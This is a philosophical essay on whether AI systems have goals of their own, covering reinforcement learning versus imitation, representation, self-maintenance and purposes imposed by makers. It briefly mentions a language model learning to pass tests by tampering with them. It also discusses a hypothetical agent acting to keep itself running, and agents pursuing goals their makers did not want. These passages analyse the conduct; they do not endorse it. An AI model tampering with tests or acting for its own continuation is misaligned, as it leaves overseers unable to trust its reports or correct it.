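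Gradient descent doesn't need a population of competing variants, but this difference from selection probably doesn't matter much. Suppose a programmer trains one network by gradient descent and another by making thousands of randomly altered copies, keeping the best and repeating. If both methods happened to produce the same weights, it would be hard to believe that only the second network's parts had functions. Selection seemed relevant because it makes a trait's existence depend on its effects, and the same is at least roughly true of a trained network's weights. However, gradient descent relies on calculations of what a small change would do, while selection relies on what organisms actually did. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection in this respect, because the system tries different actions and their actual results determine which ones training strengthens.

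### A choice between left and right

A small example shows how much the kind of training matters. A system must go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Going right gives a reward of 0 and leads to a second place, where the only move gives a reward of 3 and ends the run. Recorded demonstrators went left 70 per cent of the time.

An imitator can learn from the recordings with a single number, p, its probability of going left. After each recorded choice, the training program changes p by the rule

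p ← p + α(y − p)

where y is 1 if the demonstrator went left and 0 if the demonstrator went right, and α sets the size of the step. If p is 0.5 and α is 0.1, a demonstrator going left raises p to 0.55, and one going right lowers it to 0.45. The average change is α(0.7 − p), which is zero only when p is 0.7. The imitator therefore learns to go left about 70 per cent of the time. Next-word training works in much the same way, changing the model's score for each word according to the difference between what the text contained and the probability the model gave it.

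A reward-trained system can use Q-learning, the method that Butlin describes. It stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each move, it updates the estimate by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. With α at 0.5, γ at 0.9 and every estimate starting at 0, three runs might go like this:

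| Run | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Estimate for the second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goes left | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Goes right | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3. Goes right | 0.5 | 0.675 | 2.25 |

After the second run, left still has a higher estimate than right, because the reward of 3 has raised only the estimate for the move that produced it. On the third run, going right leads to a place now rated at 1.5, so the estimate for right rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.5, or 0.675, and overtakes left. With more practice, the estimates approach 1 for left and 2.7 for right. The system must sometimes try the option with the lower estimate, or it would have gone left every time after the first run.

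Once trained, the imitator receives an average reward of 1.6 per run, and the reward-trained system receives 3 whenever it takes its preferred route. The rewards don't appear in the imitator's rule, so it would learn the same thing from the same recordings if the 3 were raised to 300. If that reward fell to 0.5, the reward-trained system would learn to go left.

### Butlin's case for agency

Butlin argues that reinforcement learning produces agents, while supervised learning, which trains a system on examples paired with correct answers, does not. The imitator is trained by supervised learning, with the demonstrator's actions as the correct answers.

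Butlin holds that an agent must have learned to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs. This learning must have been sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it used information about how outputs affect later inputs and worked to increase some kind of feedback over a whole run. The reward-trained system goes right because going right made a later reward available. AlexNet could not learn this way, because its answer to one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next.

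Butlin also distinguishes goals from functions. Training can give a function to one part of a system, such as AlexNet's panda pattern, but a goal belongs to a whole system, because only the whole system goes through a run and receives the reward. A system has a goal, in Butlin's sense, when its outputs come from a process that selected them for their contribution to reward over such runs.

Some reinforcement learning systems learn a model of their surroundings and use it to look several moves ahead. Others simply record how much reward followed each action and favour the actions with the best averages. Butlin counts both as agents. He generally excludes systems that learn only which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation the system faces next. He also excludes a robot programmed to follow the best route through a maze, because it didn't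 learn the route.

The hardest case for Butlin is a perfect imitator. If all the demonstrators had discovered the payment of 3 and always gone right, the imitator would learn to go right every time, just like the reward-trained system. Butlin denies that the imitator would be an agent. The payment explains why the demonstrators went right, and so explains the recordings, but the imitator's own learning was never sensitive to it.

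Butlin correctly describes how the two systems came to go right, but it is less clear that this history determines which of them has a goal. Artiga discusses an example from the philosopher Carolyn Price, in which a lion cub learns how and what to hunt by watching older lions. The cub gets no feedback, so Artiga agrees that this learning isn't selection. Yet when the cub first stalks an antelope, it surely wants the antelope. A defender of Butlin can reply that the cub is hungry and the left-right imitator has nothing like hunger. But in that case the imitator has no goal because of something it lacks now, and learning by imitation doesn't itself rule out a goal.

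Butlin considers basing agency on a system's present reasoning instead, but objects that this would not separate AlexNet from DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. He holds that a reward-trained system remains an agent after its developers freeze its weights, because its past learning still explains what it does. He accepts that an accidental duplicate of the system would not be an agent, and that Swampman would not be one either.

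Butlin uses "goal" in a narrow sense. He says it doesn't cover a person having a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour that Dickinson tested in rats. He also leaves it to further work to check whether his account classes most animals as agents and most plants as non-agents. So his argument gives good reason to think that reward-trained systems have a standard of success that imitators lack, but much weaker reason to think that imitators can't have goals in any sense.

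### Language models receive both kinds of training

In 2022 Butlin judged that language models trained only to predict text were not agents. If such a model predicts "cat" during training where the text has "dog", its next input still contains "dog", so it can't learn to use its outputs to influence what comes next. When people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but nothing in training rewarded it for making use of this.

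Most language models in use today have also been trained with reinforcement learning. The clearest case is training on software tasks, where each error message depends on the edit the model just made. Developers usually adjust the probabilities of the model's actions directly instead of storing estimates of each action's value, as in Q-learning, but a reward at the end still makes the steps that led to it more likely. This training meets Butlin's conditions. If it shaped how the agent in Zhao and colleagues' data worked, that agent may have failed by its own standard when it built its website in the wrong folder.

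Training on people's preferences is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as one output. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model that scores new replies. If each word of a reply counts as a separate output, early words affect later inputs and the score comes at the end, so Butlin's conditions seem to hold. If the whole reply counts as one output, the training looks more like the slot machines.

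A newer method, direct preference optimisation, doesn't use the second model. It makes the preferred reply in each recorded pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, so the model's own outputs need not affect anything it receives in training. Two chatbots could then behave almost identically while only one was an agent, merely because their developers chose different training methods.

A single model's habits have mixed origins. A software agent may run the tests after every edit because programmers in its training text did so, or because its attempts scored better when it did. Butlin's view can accommodate this mixture, because he holds that systems become agents gradually, as the right kind of learning explains more of their outputs. To find the origin of a particular habit, researchers could compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, or change what earns reward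 and see whether the habit changes.

Learning from reward can also produce the wrong behavior. Artiga imagines a mouse, Natasha, who falls ill after eating blackberries spoiled by acid rain and learns to avoid blackberries, the most nutritious fruit in her diet. She learned this the same way a mouse learns to avoid a poisonous plant, so the learning process alone can't explain why she has made a mistake. It is a mistake because this kind of learning evolved because it kept mice from eating poison. A language model that learns to pass tests by tampering with them has likewise learned what its training rewarded. But its learning process didn't evolve, so the only standard for calling this a mistake is what its developers intended.

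### What training selects for

A system can have a goal about the world only if something in it represents the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training can produce such representations even when a model receives only text. For an inner state to represent something, they argue, it must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

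They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet, because a language model learns from text that people wrote, and the world affected what those people wrote. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training with human preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. Training then strengthens inner states that help the model give accurate answers, and those states help because they carry information about the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that tracking the facts becomes the states' function. A model that makes things up can still have states with this function, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

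In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) objects that it would be odd for such a marginal procedure to make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since the procedure isn't what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, because simple organisms have states that represent things, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without having any such states.

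Coelho Mollo and Millière argue tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves from records of Othello games, without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers found that its internal activity encoded which squares were empty and which player held the others. When they altered the activity to change the owner of a piece, the model's predictions changed to match. Keeping track of the board evidently helped it predict moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited areas, because most text doesn't follow rules as strict as Othello's.

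*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes the opposite side, arguing that language models have trouble meeting the condition about selection history. It concludes that the inner states of a model trained only on text represent which words occur together, and that further training redirects them towards what people believe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, makes a related complaint that the selection history of language models gets its connection to the world from human raters. A frog's selection history doesn't depend on raters in this way, because a frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry whatever anyone thinks of its performance.

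Both sides can accept that training gives a model's inner states functions of some kind. Otherwise, the model's history couldn't show that those states are about facts or that they are about word patterns. Coelho Mollo and Millière must also show that the states survived training because they tracked the facts, while their opponents must show that the states survived only because they matched the text or the raters' opinions.

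Cases where the raters are wrong can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose most raters believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Training will then favour a state that tracks what raters believe over one that tracks what astronauts can see. When the raters are right, both states earn the same reward, so those cases can't show that training selected for tracking the facts. The opponents therefore have the stronger argument about training on human judgements. Coelho Mollo and Millière could still say that raters' opinions mostly depend on the facts, and that the whole chain from facts to opinions to reward explains why the states survived. But this again raises the question of whether a cat's stalking is for the bird or for the kittens.

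Their case is stronger when no human rater decides the model's reward. If a program written by the model crashes, believing that it should have worked doesn't change the result. People write the tests, so their opinions still decide what counts as success, but whether a program passes depends on what the program does. Inner states that help a model predict what code will do can therefore survive training because of how code actually behaves, which is a small part of the world but not a pattern in text or an opinion.

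On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, attaching a language model to a robot doesn't automatically give the model's states new functions. They discuss SayCan, a robot in which a language model breaks instructions into simple movements. The model's states gained no new functions there because nobody trained it further on whether those movements succeeded. The same reasoning applies to a model that developers place in a new scaffold without further training. In a later blog post, they ask whether the model, the scaffold or a loop that runs through both does the representing in such systems.

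Tracking the world is still different from having a goal. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave open whether language models have minds, and Othello-GPT can keep track of a board without trying to win. Its training rewarded it only for predicting the next move in the record, including bad moves, and never for winning. A model that had learned by playing Othello for reward would also meet Butlin's conditions, and its history would explain both what its states were about and what its moves were for.

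## How self-maintenance could give a system goals

According to theories that ground goals in selection, a system's goals depend on its past, either its ancestry or its training. In a rival tradition, they depend on what the system is doing now to stay in existence. On this view, even Swampman's first thirst is a real desire, because his body needs water now.

### From Kant's tree to organisational closure

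In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant compared a watch with a tree. The wheels of a watch move one another but don't make one another, and a watch can't replace a broken part. A tree grows its own leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose and described it as both cause and effect of itself. He thought people have to study trees as if they had purposes, but he didn't think science could show that they really do.

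In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela restated the idea without mentioning purposes. They defined a living thing by its autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces both the components that carry out those processes and a boundary between the network and its surroundings. Maturana and Varela thought purposes existed only in observers' descriptions. Varela later changed his mind, and in a 2002 paper he and Andreas Weber argued that a system that makes itself has a real purpose, which is to go on existing.

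In their theory of autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela described the cell as closed, even though it is open to its surroundings, taking in food and giving off heat and waste. Montévil and Mossio (2015) complain that they never explained how a cell could be both, or which of its constituents formed the closed loop. They distinguish the materials that flow through a cell from the structures that direct the flow, which they call constraints. An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. Enzymes eventually wear out, though, and the cell needs other enzymes to make new ones. A set of constraints has organisational closure when each one depends on another for its upkeep and helps to maintain at least one other. A cell can therefore exchange materials such as sugar and water with its surroundings while its constraints form a closed loop.

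Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, built a theory of functions on closure. In outline, a trait has a function if

- it helps to maintain the organisation of the system it belongs to,
- that organisation in turn produces and maintains the trait, and
- the organisation is differentiated, meaning that it makes distinct parts that contribute in different ways.

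The heart supplies blood to the lungs, liver and muscles, which help keep it alive. Its thumping sound maintains nothing, so the sound isn't a function. As in Wright's formula, hearts exist because they pump, but here the explanation applies within a single life, since this morning's pumping is part of why the heart still exists this afternoon. Mossio and colleagues therefore claim the advantages of both older approaches. Their theory explains why a part exists, as the selected-effects theory does, and bases the part's function on what it does now, as Cummins's theory does.

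The self-maintenance account doesn't exclude lucky benefits so easily. If a doctor hears a faulty heart valve and repairs it, the thump of that patient's heart has helped to maintain the body that produces it. Mossio and colleagues raise a similar objection to a rival theory, on which a function is any effect that tends to improve survival. They point out that almost any effect would do so in some imaginable situation. They could reply to the doctor example that the doctor isn't part of the patient's organisation, but that reply depends heavily on where the organisation ends.

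Diseased organs are another difficulty, because a heart that can't pump doesn't maintain anything. Barandiaran and Rama answer that the rest of the body "presupposes" the heart's work. The liver, lungs and veins can keep going only if blood arrives at a certain rate, which changes with circumstances. Their current needs set the standard for what the heart should be doing, and a weak heart fails to meet it. After death the other organs no longer need anything, so on this theory the heart has lost its function. On the selected-effects theory it still has one, but this disagreement seems to matter very little.

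### A standard without ancestors

The bacterium *E. coli* shows how such a loop might give a whole system a goal. It takes in sugar through its membrane and breaks it down for energy and raw materials, which its metabolism uses to build proteins, fats and other large molecules. The fats form the membrane, and pumps and channels in it keep the fluid inside the cell within the narrow range of conditions in which new proteins fold into working shapes. Some of those proteins are enzymes that run the metabolism, and others make up the receptors and rotating tails that the cell uses to find more sugar. If any of these processes stops for long, the others stop too.

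In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that this organisation determines what is good and bad for the cell. Sugar is good for the cell because it keeps the process going, and a poison that damages the membrane is bad for it. We can see this without knowing anything about the cell's ancestors. If chemists assembled an identical cell from scratch, it would need sugar just as much.

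Self-maintenance makes it easier to judge whether the bacteria in Lee and McShea's channel made a mistake by swimming towards a chemical they couldn't digest. The swimming used energy and brought in no food, so by this standard it was a mistake, regardless of whether such swimming helped earlier bacteria.

A sceptic can accept all these facts about the cell and still deny that they supply any standard. A hurricane lasts only while it stays over warm water, but nobody thinks it has failed when it reaches land. Some critics suspect that the organisational account depends on an unstated value judgement that it is good for things to persist. Defenders can reply that the standard, like Millikan's, is purely descriptive and only sorts a system's activities by whether they keep the system going. But one can sort a hurricane's movements in the same way, so this doesn't yet explain why the cell should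 have a goal and the hurricane shouldn't.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a philosopher of cognitive science, pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone is all or nothing, since a system either is still making itself or has fallen apart. A cell that makes its own membrane but can't change what it does may survive a fall in the sugar supply because it can tolerate some shortage, but nothing in it responds to the fall as a change for the worse. Di Paolo therefore adds a requirement he calls adaptivity, which is that the system must be able to detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and act to move away from them.

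*E. coli* partly meets this requirement by swimming for longer when conditions are improving. Barandiaran and Moreno similarly argue that metabolism is enough to ground norms, but that adaptivity also needs a regulatory subsystem partly decoupled from the rest of the system. *E. coli*'s receptors respond to any molecule that fits them, whether or not the cell can digest it. This lets the cell change course before it starves, but it also explains how Lee and McShea's bacteria could go wrong.

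### Starting, adjusting and giving up

A cell has few goals, but people pursue thousands, most of which have little to do with staying alive. Barandiaran and Rama try to account for these by finding self-maintenance in behaviour as well as in metabolism. They compare a habit to a river, which cuts its bed deeper as it flows and so keeps flowing the same way. Each time someone repeats a habit, the nerves and muscles that support it get better at it. Barandiaran and Rama think a single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but that a web of habits that depend on one another amounts to an identity, which the person's actions can strengthen or undermine.

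Goals form a hierarchy beneath that identity. Barandiaran and Rama describe a party guest who wants a ginger ale in a particular old glass. The guest tries the fridge, the pantry and a nearby shop before finding some at a café, then goes back to look for the glass. Searching each place is a means to getting the drink, and the drink is a means to feeling at home at the party.

They set three conditions for behaviour like this to be genuinely goal-directed. First, the goal must shape the behaviour from the start. Someone who finds a 50-euro note on a walk was not walking to get the note, but does bend down to get it. Second, while the behaviour lasts, the agent must be able to correct for disturbances or switch methods when something blocks the way. Third, how the behaviour ends must depend on the goal. If the agent succeeds, it moves on to something else. If it fails, it tries again, adjusts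 its method, finds a substitute, or gives up and turns to another goal that fits its wider aims.

Persistence and plasticity, the traditional marks of goal-directedness, fall mostly under the middle condition. The condition about endings is Barandiaran and Rama's main addition. It excludes a faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same cycle, but not someone who knocks several times at a door, because getting an answer can take several knocks. It also avoids a problem with defining a goal as whatever state a system settles into. All living things die, so that definition would make death their goal.

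Barandiaran and Rama apply the conditions to a well-known mistake that babies make. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and a baby of eight to twelve months finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the baby watches, but after a few seconds' delay, the baby reaches for A. They argue that this is an error because the practised reach no longer fits the search it is supposed to serve, regardless of what reaching did for the baby's ancestors. Babies do better if they sit for the A trials and stand for the B trials. This supports the explanation, since changing posture disrupts the practised reach without giving the baby new information about the toy.

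Software agents meet the three conditions fairly well. An agent that tries a different command after an error message has found a substitute, though the agents in Zhao and colleagues' data that stuck with a failed method are more like the washing machine. But Barandiaran and Rama would not say that even the successful agents have goals, because they also require a goal to belong to a self-maintaining web of habits. They write that a robot halting at the end of its task may simply have followed instructions and be indifferent to having succeeded.

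Language models have something a little like a self-reinforcing habit. A model's text becomes part of its own input, so a pattern tends to continue once it has begun, as when the agents in Menon and colleagues' experiment were given a record of drift and kept drifting. But this is closer to the parasite than to the web. Today's agents are excluded by the self-maintenance requirement, not by the three conditions on behaviour, so the case against their having goals depends on how good the reasons for that requirement are.

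### Language models as mimics

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that no algorithm on an ordinary computer can be an agent. An organism's first goal is to keep making itself, and nobody gave it that goal, whereas people supply a program's objective, its data and the machine it runs on.

Jaeger traces the difference to the way engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many different programs. A cell has no such separation, because its genes, the software in this comparison, help to build the hardware by specifying the enzymes that read them. A program doesn't build the chips it runs on or work to stay in existence. People can store it, erase it and load it again, and it runs as well as before. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive", and proposes renaming artificial intelligence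 "algorithmic mimicry".

In the same article, Jaeger predicted that AI systems without agency would be unable to cope with ambiguity or ill-defined problems. This prediction has held up poorly, since agents now routinely take a loosely worded request and work out what needs doing. Either these abilities don't depend on self-maintenance, or the agents have something else that can substitute for it. This doesn't show that the agents want anything, but it removes one reason for thinking that self-maintenance matters.

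Barandiaran and Almendros reach a similar conclusion with a more careful argument. They hold that an agent must produce or at least sustain itself as an individual, that its norms must come from what it needs to continue existing, and that it must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They illustrate the last condition with a hospital patient. If a nurse does exactly what the patient's body needs, the nurse is acting rather than the patient.

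They think a language model clearly fails the first two conditions. People maintain its servers, and developers chose the measure of error used to train it. Nothing happens to the model if a conversation goes badly. It fails the last condition only in part, since a scaffold lets the model's earlier text steer what it does next. They call the model a "library-that-talks". Its output has the structure of purposeful activity because the people who wrote its training text had purposes.

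One of their arguments is weak. They say that models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them, but many of the agents in Zhao and colleagues' data recovered using only a program's output. If an error message counts as a prompt, so does the pain that makes someone drop a hot pan. Their argument about individuality is better. They point out that it is unclear whether the individual would be the text the model is processing, its weights, or the chips, which work in the same way whatever they are computing. One set of weights can also serve thousands of conversations at once, and nothing marks where one agent ends in the way a membrane does for a bacterium.

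*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) sets out a general theory of agency and gives a more graded answer. It treats organisational purpose, meaning what the parts contribute to keeping the whole going, as "one diagnostic dimension among several". Organisational purpose can't by itself separate every organism from every possible machine. The other dimensions are the exchange of matter and energy with the surroundings, closure, and the ability to revise the rules the system works by.

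López-Díaz and Gershenson use these dimensions to distinguish four conditions. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints it depends on, and goal-directed, in their narrow sense, if it also tends towards states in which it can survive. Agency requires it to act in anticipation of what may happen, and open-endedness requires it to change the range of things it can do or respond to. They don't treat the conditions as stages that every system must go through in order, because a system can meet some without meeting others.

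They also suggest ways to measure closure. One is an index that covers a system's "interpreters", the parts that connect a signal to an effect, as a receptor does:

SCI = Σ W(i) M(i) F(i) / Σ W(i)

W(i) is how much the system's survival depends on interpreter i. M(i) is 1 if the system itself makes or maintains that interpreter and 0 otherwise. F(i) is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between sensing and action, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot depends on a camera, with a weight of 3, and on a program that reads the camera's images, with a weight of 1. Disturbing either would disrupt its steering, but the robot can repair only the program. Its score is 1/(3 + 1), or 0.25, while a cell that makes all its own interpreters scores 1. The index therefore allows a machine to have partial closure. Nobody has validated the index yet, and investigators would have to estimate the weights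 by experiment.

A language model by itself falls short of this theory's requirements, since it doesn't make or maintain its hardware, power supply or sensors. But López-Díaz and Gershenson think closure could occur in any material. A model could be part of a larger system that did maintain itself, but then the agent would be the whole system, not the model.

### The candle flame

A candle flame also seems to maintain itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. But almost nobody believes that a flame has goals, so this kind of self-maintenance doesn't seem to be enough for having them.

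Mossio and colleagues require differentiation partly to exclude cases like the flame, which doesn't seem to make distinct parts with different jobs. A defender can add that the flame doesn't make its wick. Both replies depend on how closely one looks at the flame. In his 1860 lectures on the candle, Michael Faraday explained that the rising air cools the outside of the wax, so the melted wax collects in a cup with a solid rim. The flame therefore makes the cup that holds its fuel. Garson and other critics object that many simple, lifeless systems show closure when described in enough detail.

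López-Díaz and Gershenson would treat closure as a hypothesis to test by experiment. Investigators would damage a supposed part, see whether the system restores it, and check that the result doesn't depend on one way of dividing the system up. Notching the rim of a candle's cup of wax makes wax spill down the side, but a new rim can form as the candle burns down. Pulling out the wick puts the flame out for good. On that evidence, a flame has a little closure and a cell has a great deal. This is believable, but it doesn't explain why the flame has no goals at all.

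Di Paolo's regulation requirement better explains why a candle flame has no goals. The flame shrinks as the wax runs out and does nothing to get more. A bacterium both maintains itself and regulates what it does, whereas a flame only maintains itself and a thermostat only regulates. The candle shows that self-maintenance isn't sufficient for goals, but it gives no reason to think self-maintenance is necessary, although the bacterium makes that natural to suppose. People who think present structure and behaviour are enough can point out that the self-maintenance account became credible only once Di Paolo added regulation to it.

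### Goals that kill their owner

A honeybee that stings a mammal to defend the hive usually dies, because the sting tears out of her body. A mother may run into a burning house to save her child. Both seem to have goals, but pursuing those goals can destroy the self-maintaining organisation that is supposed to produce them.

In the bee's case, defenders can say that the self-maintaining system is the hive. A hive raises its own workers, stores its own food and keeps its young at a steady temperature. The bee's death then resembles the death of the cells between an embryo's fingers, which is bad for those cells and good for the body. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) explains reproduction, which does little to maintain the parent, in a similar way. It treats parents and offspring as stages of one organisation that outlasts each of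 them.

Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring and other relatives. This is the usual evolutionary explanation, and it is probably right about why bees sting. But it depends on what stinging did for the genes of earlier bees, so anyone who uses it to explain what gives the bee her goal is relying on the selection view.

If the goal belongs to a larger system, such as the hive, it isn't clear that the bee has one, just as the body's goal of keeping its oxygen steady isn't the heart's goal. Appealing to a larger system also fails to explain the goal of someone who dies trying to save a stranger, since the two don't belong to any one organisation that maintains itself in the way a hive does.

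Barandiaran and Almendros hold that people's goals ultimately rest on preserving their identity. This suggests another reply, that a mother who stayed outside might feel she was no longer the person she had been. But going in won't preserve her identity if the roof falls and kills her, and she is probably not thinking about her identity anyway. Her goal is for the child to live, and she achieves it if the child survives, even if she dies.

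Defenders have a stronger position if they say that self-maintenance makes a being capable of having goals, but that not all of its goals have to serve self-maintenance. The mother's rescue can then count as a goal even if it does nothing to maintain her. But self-maintenance was mainly supposed to supply the standard for whether an action succeeds, and on this view the standard for her rescue comes from something else, such as what she has learned and how her mind is working now. Defenders would then have to explain why something with the same kind of learning and inner workings, but no self-maintaining body, would have no goals.

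### Software that pays its own rent

Suppose someone sets up a language-model agent to build websites for money and use its earnings to pay for the servers it runs on. If it falls behind on the rent, the hosting company deletes it. The agent tracks its balance, and when money is short it takes on more work or moves to a cheaper server. Whether trained systems would try to protect themselves without such a set-up is a separate question about behaviour.

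This agent would come much closer to meeting Di Paolo's requirement than an agent whose user pays. Its survival would depend on what it did, and it would respond to signs of trouble before it was too late. Jaeger could object that a copy might still sit on a disk for years without doing anything to preserve itself. But laboratories keep *E. coli* in freezers for decades, and nobody takes that as a reason to deny that the bacteria have goals once they thaw.

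What happens while the system is active seems more important, and there the comparison favours Jaeger. A cell constantly replaces its own proteins and membrane as they break down. The contents of a computer's working memory also fade within seconds unless renewed, but the hardware renews them, whatever program is running.

An agent can depend on others and still maintain itself. People can't make vitamin C, and they rely on plants for oxygen. López-Díaz and Gershenson allow for such dependence as long as the system regenerates the constraints through which it uses what it takes in. The agent pays to use chips that it neither makes nor repairs, much as a virus multiplies only with its host's machinery. It would be less like a virus if it controlled robots that replaced worn-out processors. If it also ran the power stations and chip factories, the whole arrangement might well have closure,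 even though no part of it would be alive.

So the account allows for non-biological systems. Its strict form requires a body that decays, or at least hardware that wears out and that the system itself renews. A looser form would require only that the system's survival depends on what it does and that it acts to keep itself going. The rent-paying agent would meet this looser requirement, and so might some robots that have to keep their battery charge within limits.

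The argument about the bacterium doesn't clearly favour the strict form. Sugar is good for the cell because the cell will cease to exist without it, and the agent will likewise cease to exist if it doesn't pay its rent. A defender of the strict form can reply that the danger to the cell comes from its own chemistry, while the danger to the agent comes from a billing rule that someone could cancel.

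As that reply suggests, the looser form has the odd consequence that whether the agent has a goal depends entirely on who pays for its server. Suppose two copies of the agent build the same website, making and correcting the same errors, but one pays for its own server while a user pays for the other's. Only the first copy has a goal, and it would lose that goal if somebody else took over its rent for good. People who inherit a fortune don't stop wanting things, and defenders can explain this by saying that the heirs' bodies still have to maintain themselves, whoever buys the food. That explanation doesn't extend to the agent, because it has no such body.

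## Goals of a system's own and goals set by its makers

The agent that builds websites does so because somebody told it to, regardless of who pays for the server. Many people would say this is the main reason to doubt that the goal is the agent's own. On this view, the user wants the website, and the agent is headed for it only as a hired van is headed for the hirer's new flat.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has developed this thought into a theory. *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (Shea, 2026) introduces his article in *Mind & Language*. He says that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but that these come from outside, whereas living agents have purposes of their own. In the natural world, he writes, such purposes arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour". He thinks this doesn't happen in current AI systems, even when they start pursuing goals that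 their makers didn't want. But he denies that only living matter could give rise to such purposes. He thinks AI systems could come to have them, and already sees "tiny hints" of this.

Shea's position is harder to defend than that of Jaeger, who thinks an algorithm either acts on behalf of an agent or doesn't act at all. Jaeger can point to life as the difference between agents and algorithms, while Shea needs a difference that rules out today's AI agents, including the disobedient ones, but not every future machine.

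*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) defines agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. A system could have plenty of that capacity while serving only other people's purposes, so calling it an agent doesn't show that it has goals of its own.

### Beds, footballers and embryos

The idea that made things get their purposes from the people who make and use them goes back to Aristotle. An oak grows, feeds itself and reproduces by its own nature. A bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use beds for that, and what it does by nature, such as burning, it does because it is wood. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) treats an AI system as the same kind of thing as a bed, though much more complicated. Silicon conducts electricity by nature, but serving users is not part of its nature, just as supporting sleepers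 is not part of the nature of wood.

Unlike beds, however, AI agents make plans. In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane accepts that agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals while working on a task, but he thinks these mean nothing apart from the aims that people set. In football, running past a defender is a sub-goal because the player is trying to score. Without that larger goal, it is just running about.

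Unlike a bed built by a carpenter, a model has abilities that its developers let grow in training. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) replies that training only adjusts weights towards an end set from outside, while an embryo builds its own body. That difference is real, but it is less clear that it bears on goals. A woman's wish to become a judge, for example, forms long after she was an embryo, through years of learning that change the connections in a brain she already has.

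*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) challenges this contrast by arguing that a bacterium also only follows rules, so any meaning its surroundings have for it is in the mind of an observer. On this view, a system has a perspective of its own only if it can explain its behaviour as the pursuit of goals. This criterion is odd because it excludes dogs, which can't give such explanations, but not language models, which readily do.

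### What designers and users contribute

People's intentions do settle some facts about an AI system, and a 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, tries to show how far this goes. Coelho Mollo and Millière use training history to explain what a model's inner states represent, whereas the conference paper uses what it calls deployment functions. A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company runs to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only taught it to predict text. The function of each part of the system is then whatever it does to help the whole system do its job.

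The paper argues that a part can get its function from its makers' goals even if they don't know what the part does. This matters because engineers mostly don't know what the parts of a trained network do, so they can hardly intend them to do it. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. Forming plates was the minerals' function because it was how they contributed to that goal.

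Deployment functions allow for failure, since a part that doesn't make its usual contribution is malfunctioning. They also suit engineers who study the insides of models, because those engineers usually care more about how a model does its present job, or why it does it badly, than about what training once rewarded.

This works well for tools. Suppose a security firm uses a model to find holes in software so that the firm can fix them, and a thief steals a copy to break in through the holes. The two copies have the same weights but different deployment functions. That seems right about what each copy is for, as it would be for a stolen crowbar. But it means that an imposed purpose depends partly on the people around a system, and can change while the system's own activity tends toward the same results as before.

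### The guide dog

People breed guide dogs for the work, select the puppies that suit it and train them for months. Guiding is a clear example of a purpose imposed by others. But the same dog also wants food and the company of other dogs, and people regard these wants as the dog's own.

Dogs got hungry before people began breeding them, but breeders have probably altered that hunger. Eleanor Raffan and colleagues reported in 2016 that a gene variant linked to a larger appetite was much more common among assistance Labradors than among other Labradors, perhaps because greedy puppies are easier to train with treats. If that is the reason, part of a guide dog's appetite exists because it was convenient for people, but the hunger is still the dog's own.

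A goal may be a system's own even if someone produced it for their own reasons. So we can't conclude that a system's goals belong to its programmers just because they programmed it. This is consistent with Shea's view that AI systems could acquire purposes of their own, which implies that having a maker doesn't rule them out.

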